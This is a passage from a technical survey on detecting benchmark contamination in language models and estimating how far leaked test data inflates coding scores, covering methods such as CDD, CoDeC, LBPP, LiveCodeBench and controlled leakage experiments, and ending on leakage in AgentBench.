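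A related test removes text from the middle of a benchmark item and has the model fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar used 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and hid either a wrong answer option or one long word in the question. They flagged a question if the model recovered at least half of the option's tokens or the exact word. They flagged an average of 72.5% of questions across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that the models had memorized most of the sample.

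The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Reddy and Karmakar did not run the word test on questions that the models could not have seen, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. They compare it with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which almost never succeeds, but someone who has never seen a question can often fill in the missing word from the rest of the sentence. The problem would be worse in code. For example, anyone who knows Python can restore the missing letter in `sum(1 for v in values if _ > limit)`.

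### Comparing original and reworded text

Pretraining makes a model assign higher probabilities to the text it trains on. Testers measure this with the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, but simple or conventional text also has a low loss. A variant called Min-k% averages −log p over only the least likely tokens, often the lowest 20%, because unusual words and numbers are harder to predict if the model hasn't trained on the text.

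The rewording test corrects for easy text by comparing each problem with altered versions of itself:

score = loss(original) − average loss(reworded versions)

Suppose the original has a loss of 0.6 and three paraphrases have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The score is −0.4, so the model predicts the original much better than the paraphrases. The model may have seen the original in training, or the paraphrases may be clumsy. The same problem arises with code, because renaming a program's variables at random makes it less natural to any model.

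A tester without access to probabilities can compare accuracy on the original and reworded questions. Reddy and Karmakar did this with 100 MMLU questions, using GPT-4o to rewrite them. In college computer science, the subject closest to programming, average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 54.1% when the new version described key terms indirectly instead of naming them. The subject had only about 17 questions, so each model missed roughly two more on average. Working out what an indirect description refers to is also an extra step, which could lower accuracy without any contamination. The experiment therefore gives little reason to suspect a particular model's coding score.

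### Measuring how alike repeated answers are

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) starts from the idea that a model tends to repeat a memorized answer even when it chooses its words partly at random. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, first have the model produce its most likely answer to a problem, s₀. They then sample 50 more answers with some randomness and compute

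Peak = (number of samples within α × l token edits of s₀) / 50

where l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and α is normally 0.05. For answers of 100 tokens or more, a sample therefore counts as a near-match if it is at most five edits from s₀, counted in tokens instead of characters. CDD flags the problem if Peak is above 0.01. One near-match in 50 gives 0.02, so a single one is enough.

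To test CDD, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned two open code models, CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B, on HumanEval in many settings. CDD classified 71.5% of the cases correctly, with an AUC of 0.761. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen contaminated item higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.491 on the same cases.

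Dong and colleagues then applied CDD to two 2023 versions of ChatGPT with stricter settings, which required more than 20% of the samples to match s₀ exactly. CDD flagged 24% of HumanEval for the June version and 41% for the November version. It flagged 10% and 11% of a rewritten HumanEval that had new function signatures and had descriptions in German, French and Chinese. It flagged none of 90 easy Codeforces problems published after the models' training data ended.

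These results make exposure to HumanEval likely, but a confident model can also repeat itself on a short, easy function it has never seen. Dong and colleagues point out that if each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of repeating 100 tokens exactly is below 1%. But HumanEval's reference solutions average only 69 tokens, and at 0.99 per token a model would reproduce an answer of that length about half the time. The Codeforces problems don't rule this out, because ChatGPT solved only 6 to 8% of them and would have been less likely to settle on one answer. The rewritten HumanEval is a better control, though its foreign-language descriptions may also have made the model less certain.

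CDD can also miss contamination. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, leaked 32 HumanEval problems into the fine-tuning data of small Pythia models and tried to tell them from 32 others. The table gives the share of problems classified correctly for the largest model, which has 410 million parameters and went through the data three times. Sela varied how many of the model's parameters fine-tuning could change and how many copies of each leaked problem the data contained.

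| Parameters trained | Copies of each problem | CDD | Perplexity | Min-k% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.19% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 5.9% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 5.9% | 10 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| All | 10 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing would give 0.50. With 64 problems, the standard error near chance is about 6 points. Sela also chose each method's cut-off on the same problems, which makes all the figures slightly too favourable. Even so, CDD did no better than chance with one copy, when the model had certainly trained on the problems. It worked only when the model had trained enough to reproduce answers from memory.

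Sela found that perplexity detected contamination better than CDD, but Dong and colleagues found it useless on code. One likely reason is that some of Dong's models were trained on a correct solution other than the reference solution, which does not necessarily make the reference solution more probable. Dong and colleagues also pooled results from different models, whose perplexities are not directly comparable, while Sela set a separate cut-off for each model and training setting.

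### Adding examples from the same benchmark

Language models usually predict a text better after seeing similar examples in the prompt. CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) uses exceptions to this rule as a sign of exposure. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure the average log-probability of each problem's tokens, first alone and then after another problem from the same benchmark:

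Δ = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of problems for which Δ is negative. The example usually helps a model that hasn't seen the benchmark, because it shows what the problems look like. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the example adds little and can disrupt the memorized sequence.

Zawalski and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss and 78.5% for Min-k%. Each item in this test was a whole dataset, so the result does not show that CoDeC can identify individual leaked problems. Many of the training datasets also contained different kinds of text from the unseen ones, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. In a second experiment,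 which addresses this concern, the researchers fine-tuned models on datasets new to them, and their CoDeC scores rose above 90%.

They treat a score above 80% as a red flag, 60 to 80% as ambiguous, and anything lower as no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing a model with others on the same benchmark, since very varied datasets can produce high scores without exposure. Among more than 40 open-weight models, none exceeded 80% on HumanEval:

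| Model | CoDeC score on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% |
| Pythia-12B | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 12% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 1% |

Pythia-12B is a useful reference because its training corpus, the Pile, is older than HumanEval, although the Pile contains some matching code. HumanEval has 164 problems, which puts the standard error under 4 points, so the scores in the 60s are well above Pythia's. But those scores are still in the ambiguous range, and training on similar exercises could also explain them. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that the benchmark was in the training data.

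A low score does not prove that a model is uncontaminated either. Qwen's developers deliberately trained their Qwen2.5 models on the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. CoDeC gives 99% on that set for the 1.5-billion-parameter version but only 45% for the 72-billion-parameter version, which would count as no evidence of contamination. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorization, but CoDeC still failed to detect data that the larger model had trained on. Post-training may also lower the score. On HumanEval, CoDeC gives Llama-3.1-8B 39% as a base model and 17% as an assistant. Post-training can apparently raise the score too. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its heavy training for chat and reasoning makes it poor at continuing plain text.

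### How often a flag is wrong

The share of a test's flags that are correct depends on its error rates and on how common contamination is. Suppose a test flags 70% of contaminated items (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 73% of clean items (its specificity). On equal numbers of contaminated and clean items, it would classify 71.5% correctly, the same accuracy as CDD on HumanEval.

In a set of 1,000 problems, 200 of which are contaminated, the test would flag 140 of the contaminated problems and 216 (27%) of the 800 clean ones. Only about 39% of the 356 flagged problems would be contaminated. Of the 644 unflagged problems, 60, or about 9%, would also be contaminated.

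| Assumed share contaminated | Flags that are correct, specificity 73% | Flags that are correct, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 79% |
| 20% | 39% | 95% |
| 50% | 72% | 99% |

The sensitivity is 70% throughout. When contamination is rare, reducing false alarms makes a large difference, so exact reproduction of arbitrary details is much stronger evidence than a statistical score.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If 4 of 40 models had trained on a benchmark, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would on average flag 3.6 of those 4 and 3.6 of the 36 clean ones, so about half of the flagged models would be clean.

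A tester who knows the error rates can still estimate how much of a benchmark is contaminated, even without knowing which flags are correct:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.356 − 0.27) / (0.70 − 0.27), which gives the true 20%. But the error rates come from models that researchers contaminated on purpose, and the rates for a commercial model may be quite different.

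### Detection after reinforcement learning

Post-training with reinforcement learning removes much of the signal that these tests rely on. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the exact text in the training data more probable, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts. The model may therefore practise a benchmark problem many times without training on the reference solution, which need not become more probable as a result.

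*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on mathematics and logic problems. The researchers added half of each test's problems to the reinforcement learning data and checked whether detectors could tell the two halves apart. The table shows the average AUC over four tests.

| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
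|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-k% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Recall (adds unrelated text to the prompt) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

In the Self-Critique method, the tester has the model solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different approach. The tester measures the entropy at each token of both answers, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. If the entropy patterns are similar, the model may be stuck on an approach that earned rewards in training. The method needs token probabilities, but those of the three most likely tokens at each step are nearly enough.

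An AUC of 0.70 is too low to support a claim about any single problem. Two of the four tests also had only 15 contaminated and 15 clean problems, which gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.09. Self-Critique's AUC was 0.59 when Tao and colleagues tried it on a benchmark that was probably also in the model's pretraining data, as HumanEval is likely to be. They did not test code. The same reasoning should apply to code, but the AUCs may differ.

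Reinforcement learning can also weaken the traces of earlier contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks. Three probability-based detectors then had an average AUC of about 0.73. After further reinforcement learning on other questions, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The model still scored about 7 points higher on the benchmarks than one fine-tuned only on clean data, so it had not simply forgotten the questions.

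Detection was harder still when Wang and colleagues contaminated models that had already learned to reason at length. Scores rose by 3 to 12 points on average, depending on the model. The completion test had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.57, CDD 0.50 to 0.56 and the rewording test 0.46 to 0.53. The best of ten detectors averaged only about 0.6. The models' confidence had risen about as much on similar questions they had never seen as on the ones they had trained on, so there was little difference to detect.

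### Judging a 2024 or 2025 frontier model

Most leading models from these years are closed and extensively post-trained, so the useful evidence comes mainly from the text they generate. If such a model reproduces a HumanEval problem's arbitrary examples or an odd phrase from its docstring, an evaluator can conclude that it trained on that problem or a copy, but not that the developer included the problem on purpose, that the model has memorized the other 163, or that exposure raised the score by a particular amount. A high CDD or CoDeC score is weaker evidence, which justifies testing the model on new problems before trusting its result but not accusing its developer of training on the test.

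A negative result should change a judge's estimate very little. HumanEval had been public for about three years by mid-2024, with many copies on GitHub, so suppose a judge starts out 90% sure that a model trained on some of the problems. If the judge then runs a test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity and it finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 86%. The judge can report that this particular test found no sign of memorization, but cannot call the model clean.

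## Measuring how far exposure raises a score

A detection test can show that a model has probably seen a benchmark, but not how many points the exposure added to its score. Researchers estimate this inflation in two ways. Some compare a model's score on old problems with its score on problems too new for it to have seen. This works even on closed models, but the new problems may also be harder. Others train two copies of one model, include the test problems in only one copy's training data, and compare their scores. This isolates the effect of exposure but takes a lot of compute, so most such experiments use small models.

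### New problems in the style of HumanEval

Matton and colleagues pointed out leaks through copied problems, synthetic data and the choice of checkpoints, and built a new test, LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems). Annotators with experience of competitive programming wrote its 161 problems. They could take ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online but could not copy an exercise. Reviewers rejected about a third of the problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. LBPP was a held-out test for the models of mid-2024 because its problems were new and not yet public. Cohere then published it, so later models may have trained on it.

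The table gives pass@1 for 8 of the 28 models tested, with each model's rank on HumanEval and on LBPP.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank, HumanEval → LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 1 → 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 2 → 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 3 → 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 48% | 40% | 5 → 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 80% | 53% | 7 → 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% | 8 → 14 |
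| Qwen 2 72B | 74% | 67% | 42% | 11 → 7 |
| Command R+ | 65% | 61% | 22% | 18 → 20 |

All 28 models scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, by 15 to 43 points. Much of the drop must come from LBPP being harder, because its annotators had to write problems that a strong internal Cohere model could not solve. This rule may have lowered the scores of Cohere's own models, such as Command R+, more than others if they share the internal model's weaknesses. Matton and colleagues also point to the changes in rank as a possible sign of overfitting, since a test that was equally harder for every model would not change their order. Mistral Large, for example, led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 14 on LBPP.

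### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the problems its authors might have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 points either way.

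A difference between two tests contains the errors of both:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose a model scores 90% on HumanEval and 80% on 161 new problems. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.3 and 3.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. The 95% range for the 10-point gap is roughly 2 to 18 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, but its size is very uncertain. A gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. At scores near 90%, each test would need about 770 problems to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 3 points.

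Many of the rank changes on LBPP are therefore weak evidence. Claude 3 Haiku fell six places and Qwen 2 72B rose four, yet they are only 8 points apart on LBPP, where the standard error of the difference is over 5 points. Mistral Large's 18-point swing against Claude 3.5 Sonnet is nearly three standard errors. That would be convincing for a pair chosen in advance, but 28 models make 378 pairs, and chance alone could produce a couple of swings that large.

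Even a gap far too large to be chance can come from a difference in difficulty between the tests. GPT-4o's drop of 27 points from HumanEval to LBPP is six standard errors, so it would almost certainly recur with other problems of the same two kinds. But a model that had never seen HumanEval would also score lower on harder problems, and the formula cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure. Separating them requires a control, such as new problems of the same difficulty or a second model that has seen neither test.

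### Problems with known dates

Programming contests nearly provide such a control because they publish new problems in the same format every year. If a developer discloses when a model's training data ends, an evaluator can compare the model's results on problems published before and after that date. In an informal check in March 2023, Horace He found that GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones.

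Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, studied this pattern on a larger scale. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose main training data ended in September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems released before that date and 1,378 released after it. They also counted how often GitHub repositories mentioned each problem, and estimated how the logarithm of that count and the problem's difficulty rating affected the odds that a model's program passed a test.

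Before the cutoff, each extra unit of the logarithm multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.045. After the cutoff, the factor was 1.000, with a 95% range of 0.986 to 1.014. Exposure is the better explanation, because if widely copied problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed, the link should have continued after the cutoff. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear. Its factor fell from 1.025 to 1.014 after the cutoff, but the later range extends to 1.030, so the link may not have weakened.

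The effect on Codeforces was small, since a factor of 1.045 would raise a pass rate of 20% to only 20.7%. It was much larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. Roberts and colleagues had the models give the final number without writing code. GPT-4's factor was 1.478 for puzzles from before the cutoff, and neither model solved any of the more than 70 later ones. A correct number without a calculation suggests memorization, so this is good evidence of exposure. But none of these factors estimates inflation, because they compare widely copied problems with rarely copied ones instead of seen problems with unseen ones. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that something they didn't measure could affect both exposure and performance.

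In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark that they planned to keep extending. They collected problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests and recorded each contest's date, so that evaluators could limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ended. The first version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024.

The clearest drop was in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released in September 2023. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its official cutoff in November 2023. Harder contests probably don't explain the drops, because several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, showed none. Scores on AtCoder also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the affected models had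 trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

Some of the smaller drops could be chance. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of those published later. If problems were published at an even rate, the later period had about 160, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points. The drop of 8.2 points is then just within the 95% margin. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) extended *LiveCodeBench* to 612 problems and reported another drop, for a Claude 3 model after April 2024. But the 2024 paper gives August 2023 as the Claude 3 cutoff, so problems published between those dates should also have been new to the model. The drop appears in a plot of two-month windows with about 40 problems each, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 8 points.

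*LiveCodeBench* also offers a better comparison with HumanEval than LBPP does. Jain and colleagues tested models on HumanEval+ and on the easy *LiveCodeBench* problems published since September 2023. Base models and closed models scored about the same on both, so the two tests are about equally hard for them. Many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy *LiveCodeBench* problems. Difficulty alone can't easily explain a gap of 33.5 points when other models show almost none. Fine-tuning on HumanEval itself could produce such a gap, but so could fine-tuning on many short exercises, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the open models' fine-tuning data may have lacked variety.

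The benchmark has since lost its advantage. Its newest version has more than 1,000 problems, the latest from 2025. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by an evaluation company, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in first place on 1 September 2026 with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. The three scores are within about one standard error of one another. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, and *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the newest version as only a "legacy" link to earlier work. A model with training data from 2026 may have seen any of the problems in that version, so its score cannot count as a result on unseen problems.

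### Rewritten problems

Researchers can also alter old problems so that a memorized answer no longer works. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) describes EvoEval, a suite made by having a language model turn existing benchmark problems into new ones aimed at different domains. Across 51 models, performance was on average 39.4% lower on EvoEval than on standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%, and the models' rankings changed considerably.

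The new problems are probably harder than the originals, since even the smallest drop was nearly 20%. The differences between models' drops are more informative, but a weak model may lose more than a strong one on harder problems without having seen the originals. A useful control would be a model whose training data ended before HumanEval appeared in July 2021. Its drop would measure how much harder the rewritten problems are, and any extra drop in a newer model of similar strength would be better evidence of exposure.

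### Leaking a test on purpose

A controlled experiment compares two copies of a model, one exposed to the test problems and one not. Both take the same test, so differences in difficulty can't explain a gap between their scores. The version that takes the least compute adds the test problems during fine-tuning. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues more than doubled CodeLlama's HumanEval score this way, using only reworded problems.

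Wang and colleagues measured a smaller gain on harder tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean reasoning examples plus three copies each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples instead. Its score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 AIME but stayed at 77.5% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. The same model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of clean data raised the average more than the leaked benchmarks did.

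Fine-tuning experiments of this kind concentrate the test material at the end of training. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that they are easier to run on large models but show less clearly how leaks scattered through a pretraining corpus affect scores. Measuring that effect requires inserting test problems during pretraining.

### Forgetting during pretraining

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 similar questions out of the data for comparison. They also removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not reveal the answer to another.

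How far exposure raises a score depends heavily on how much other text the model was trained on. Researchers often measure that amount against the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table shows accuracy for models trained on the recommended amount, by how often the questions appeared in training.

| Parameters | Never | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
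|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of a question raised the largest model's score by about 16 points. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, larger models gained more from the leaked questions. Four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Training on more text reduced the gain. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text and nothing measurable at 15 times that amount.

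This happens because models forget. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the questions during one early stretch of training, then continued training on fresh text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a repeat of the experiment in which most of the effect also disappeared, but a statistically significant difference remained for the questions seen 144 times, so "completely forgotten" may be slightly too strong.

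A test on a larger model gave a similar result. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted four benchmarks into its training data four times each. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ, which also shrinks what earlier examples contributed to them. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, so about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this. From the published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B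 has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%.

HumanEval may be harder for a model to forget than these benchmarks. Copies of its problems are all over GitHub, so they are likely to turn up throughout training, and Bordt and colleagues found that exposure had the strongest effect when questions were spread evenly through training. Forgetting also requires a steady supply of new text. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage on leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. They did not test programming problems or post-training.

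### Leaks that return after post-training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested both. They took four open base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued pretraining two versions of each on 25 billion tokens. For one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test problems from MBPP and from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The other version had no added test problems. They added no HumanEval problems to either version and used that benchmark to check whether a gain carried over to other programming problems.

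The leaked problems raised scores sharply at first, and more on MBPP than on GSM8K. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same, so anyone who tested them then would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both copies in the same way on the benchmarks' separate training problems. One version used supervised fine-tuning. The other used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times (here sixteen) and learns from the attempts that earn more reward than the rest. The gap, which forgetting had hidden, reappeared with both methods. On MBPP and GSM8K, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points above the clean ones in all but one case, and the largest gap was 4 points.

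After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on MBPP, so the extra points there were inflation. After GRPO, they were also ahead on HumanEval, though by less than on MBPP, which suggests that the leaked problems had taught them something more general. If a leak adds 3 points on MBPP and 1 on HumanEval, the estimated inflation is 2 points, because the gain on HumanEval reflects real skill. In mathematics, where Kocyigit and Yildirim compared model sizes, the inflation estimated this way grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning and shrank with model size after GRPO.

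These results are suggestive, but most of the gaps are within the margin of error. For two scores near 50% on MBPP's 500 test problems, the 95% margin on the difference is about 6 points. On HumanEval it is about 11, so a small lead could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably somewhat narrower because both models were tested on the same problems, but these estimates leave out the variation between training runs. The main support for the finding is that nearly all the gaps had the same sign. The developers of the starting models do not publish their training data, so the models may already have been trained on MBPP and HumanEval. In that case, the experiment measured the effect of five more copies, which may be smaller than the effect of the first five.

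Bordt et al. and Kocyigit and Yildirim agree that a few copies of test data seen early in pretraining lose most of their visible effect as pretraining continues. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results also imply that a base model's score alone can't show how much a leak will help the assistant built from it.

### Practising the task without the test

Legitimate training on the type of task a benchmark uses can also raise a score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that differences in such training distort comparisons between models.

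Among 56 base models tested on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on GSM8K, those from after November 2023 outscored older models trained with the same amount of computation by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. By that date, developers had begun to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same computation, but afterward all three followed almost the same curve.

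Leaked test questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC and HellaSwag to separate the two explanations. These tests usually measure which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this form, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Because the questions were the same, memorization is an unlikely explanation, and the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice.

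They propose correcting for this by giving every model the same, sufficient practice before testing. To test the correction, they fine-tuned some older models on the task, which gave those models a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further practice for all the models then reduced this lead to less than a point. An evaluator could use MBPP's 374 training problems in a similar way, although the study did not include programming and 374 problems may be too few.

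The correction requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service. The corrected score describes a model after extra training, whereas a customer may want to know how the product performs as sold. The correction also cannot remove an advantage from leaked answers, because practice on similar problems does not teach the other models those answers. It is most useful for choosing a base model to develop further.

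### What size of inflation the evidence supports

How much exposure raises a score depends on how often the model saw the test problems, how late in training it saw them, and how well it would have scored without seeing them. Fine-tuning small and medium-sized open models on test problems or close rewrites has raised scores by about 10 to 45 points. A few copies early in a long pretraining run have a much smaller effect, from nothing measurable to about 4 points after post-training, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. StarCoderBase lies between these cases. Its HumanEval score fell by 8 points when problems with exact matches in its training data were excluded, although some of those problems were also easier.

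Large models can still memorize a benchmark in pretraining. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores of four base models from 2026, giving no credit for any problem the model had recited word for word along with its reference solution.

| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval without recited problems | MBPP | MBPP without recited problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 100.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 83.6% |
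| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 98.8% | 25.8% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 88.7% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The drop is the most that the recited problems can have added to a score. ERNIE's inflation on HumanEval is surely far below 96 points, since a current model could solve most of these short exercises without having seen them. If ERNIE's real ability matched the Tencent and DeepSeek models, which recited less than 10% of HumanEval, the inflation would be roughly 11 to 24 points. This estimate is rough because those models may also have benefited from exposure, and ERNIE may be better at programming than they are.

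None of the deliberate experiments used a leading closed model, so there is no direct estimate for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, if a model would solve 95% of HumanEval without exposure, exposure can add at most 5 points. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are probably close to this level. For a small or older model with a reported score of 90%, exposure could account for 20 points or more, especially if its developer fine-tuned it on synthetic exercises. Such a score is worth checking against new problems of similar difficulty.

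## AgentBench and training on agent tasks

A model that has memorized a HumanEval solution can pass that problem by repeating it. An AgentBench task takes many steps, so more kinds of information can leak into the training data. Some kinds help on only one task, while others help on hundreds.

### What can leak from an interactive test

Liu and colleagues include a worked example of a household task in AgentBench's prompts. The model is in a bathroom and has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. It finds a cloth and some soap at cabinet 1, opens cabinet 2, takes out the spray bottle and puts it on the toilet. Training data could contain four kinds of information about a task like this.

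| What leaks | Example | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Task instance | This instruction in this room, with the bottle in cabinet 2 | This task |
| Environment's rules | The valid commands, and the need to open a cabinet to see inside | Every task in the environment |
| Recorded run | Every command and reply, from the first cabinet to the toilet | This task, and similar tasks as an example |
| Reference answer | The final result that the grader expects | Tasks that end with a submitted answer |

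Memorizing a reference answer doesn't help in AgentBench's household task, because the model still has to move an object like a bottle. But many of the operating-system problems are questions, such as how many files a folder contains, and a model that has memorized the answer can submit it without running a command. In Mind2Web, the grader compares each click or entry with a human annotator's, so a model that has memorized the annotator's actions would get full marks.

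Learning an environment's rules is closer to practice than to contamination, but it can raise a score a great deal. Across the models that Liu and colleagues tested, 64% of household runs ended because the model chose an action that was not allowed, and 53% of database runs ended because its reply had the wrong format. Training on recorded runs of other tasks in the same environment could fix both faults without improving the model's planning.

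### The older datasets inside AgentBench

AgentBench reuses three public datasets, ALFWorld, WebShop and Mind2Web, each of which has its own training data. For ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues used 134 problems set in rooms that do not appear in the training split. For WebShop, they used the first 500 of 12,087 shopping instructions, following WebShop's official code. For Mind2Web, they used the split that tests models on unfamiliar kinds of website, which has 912 tasks from 73 sites. A developer who respects these splits can train on many similar tasks without using the test problems.

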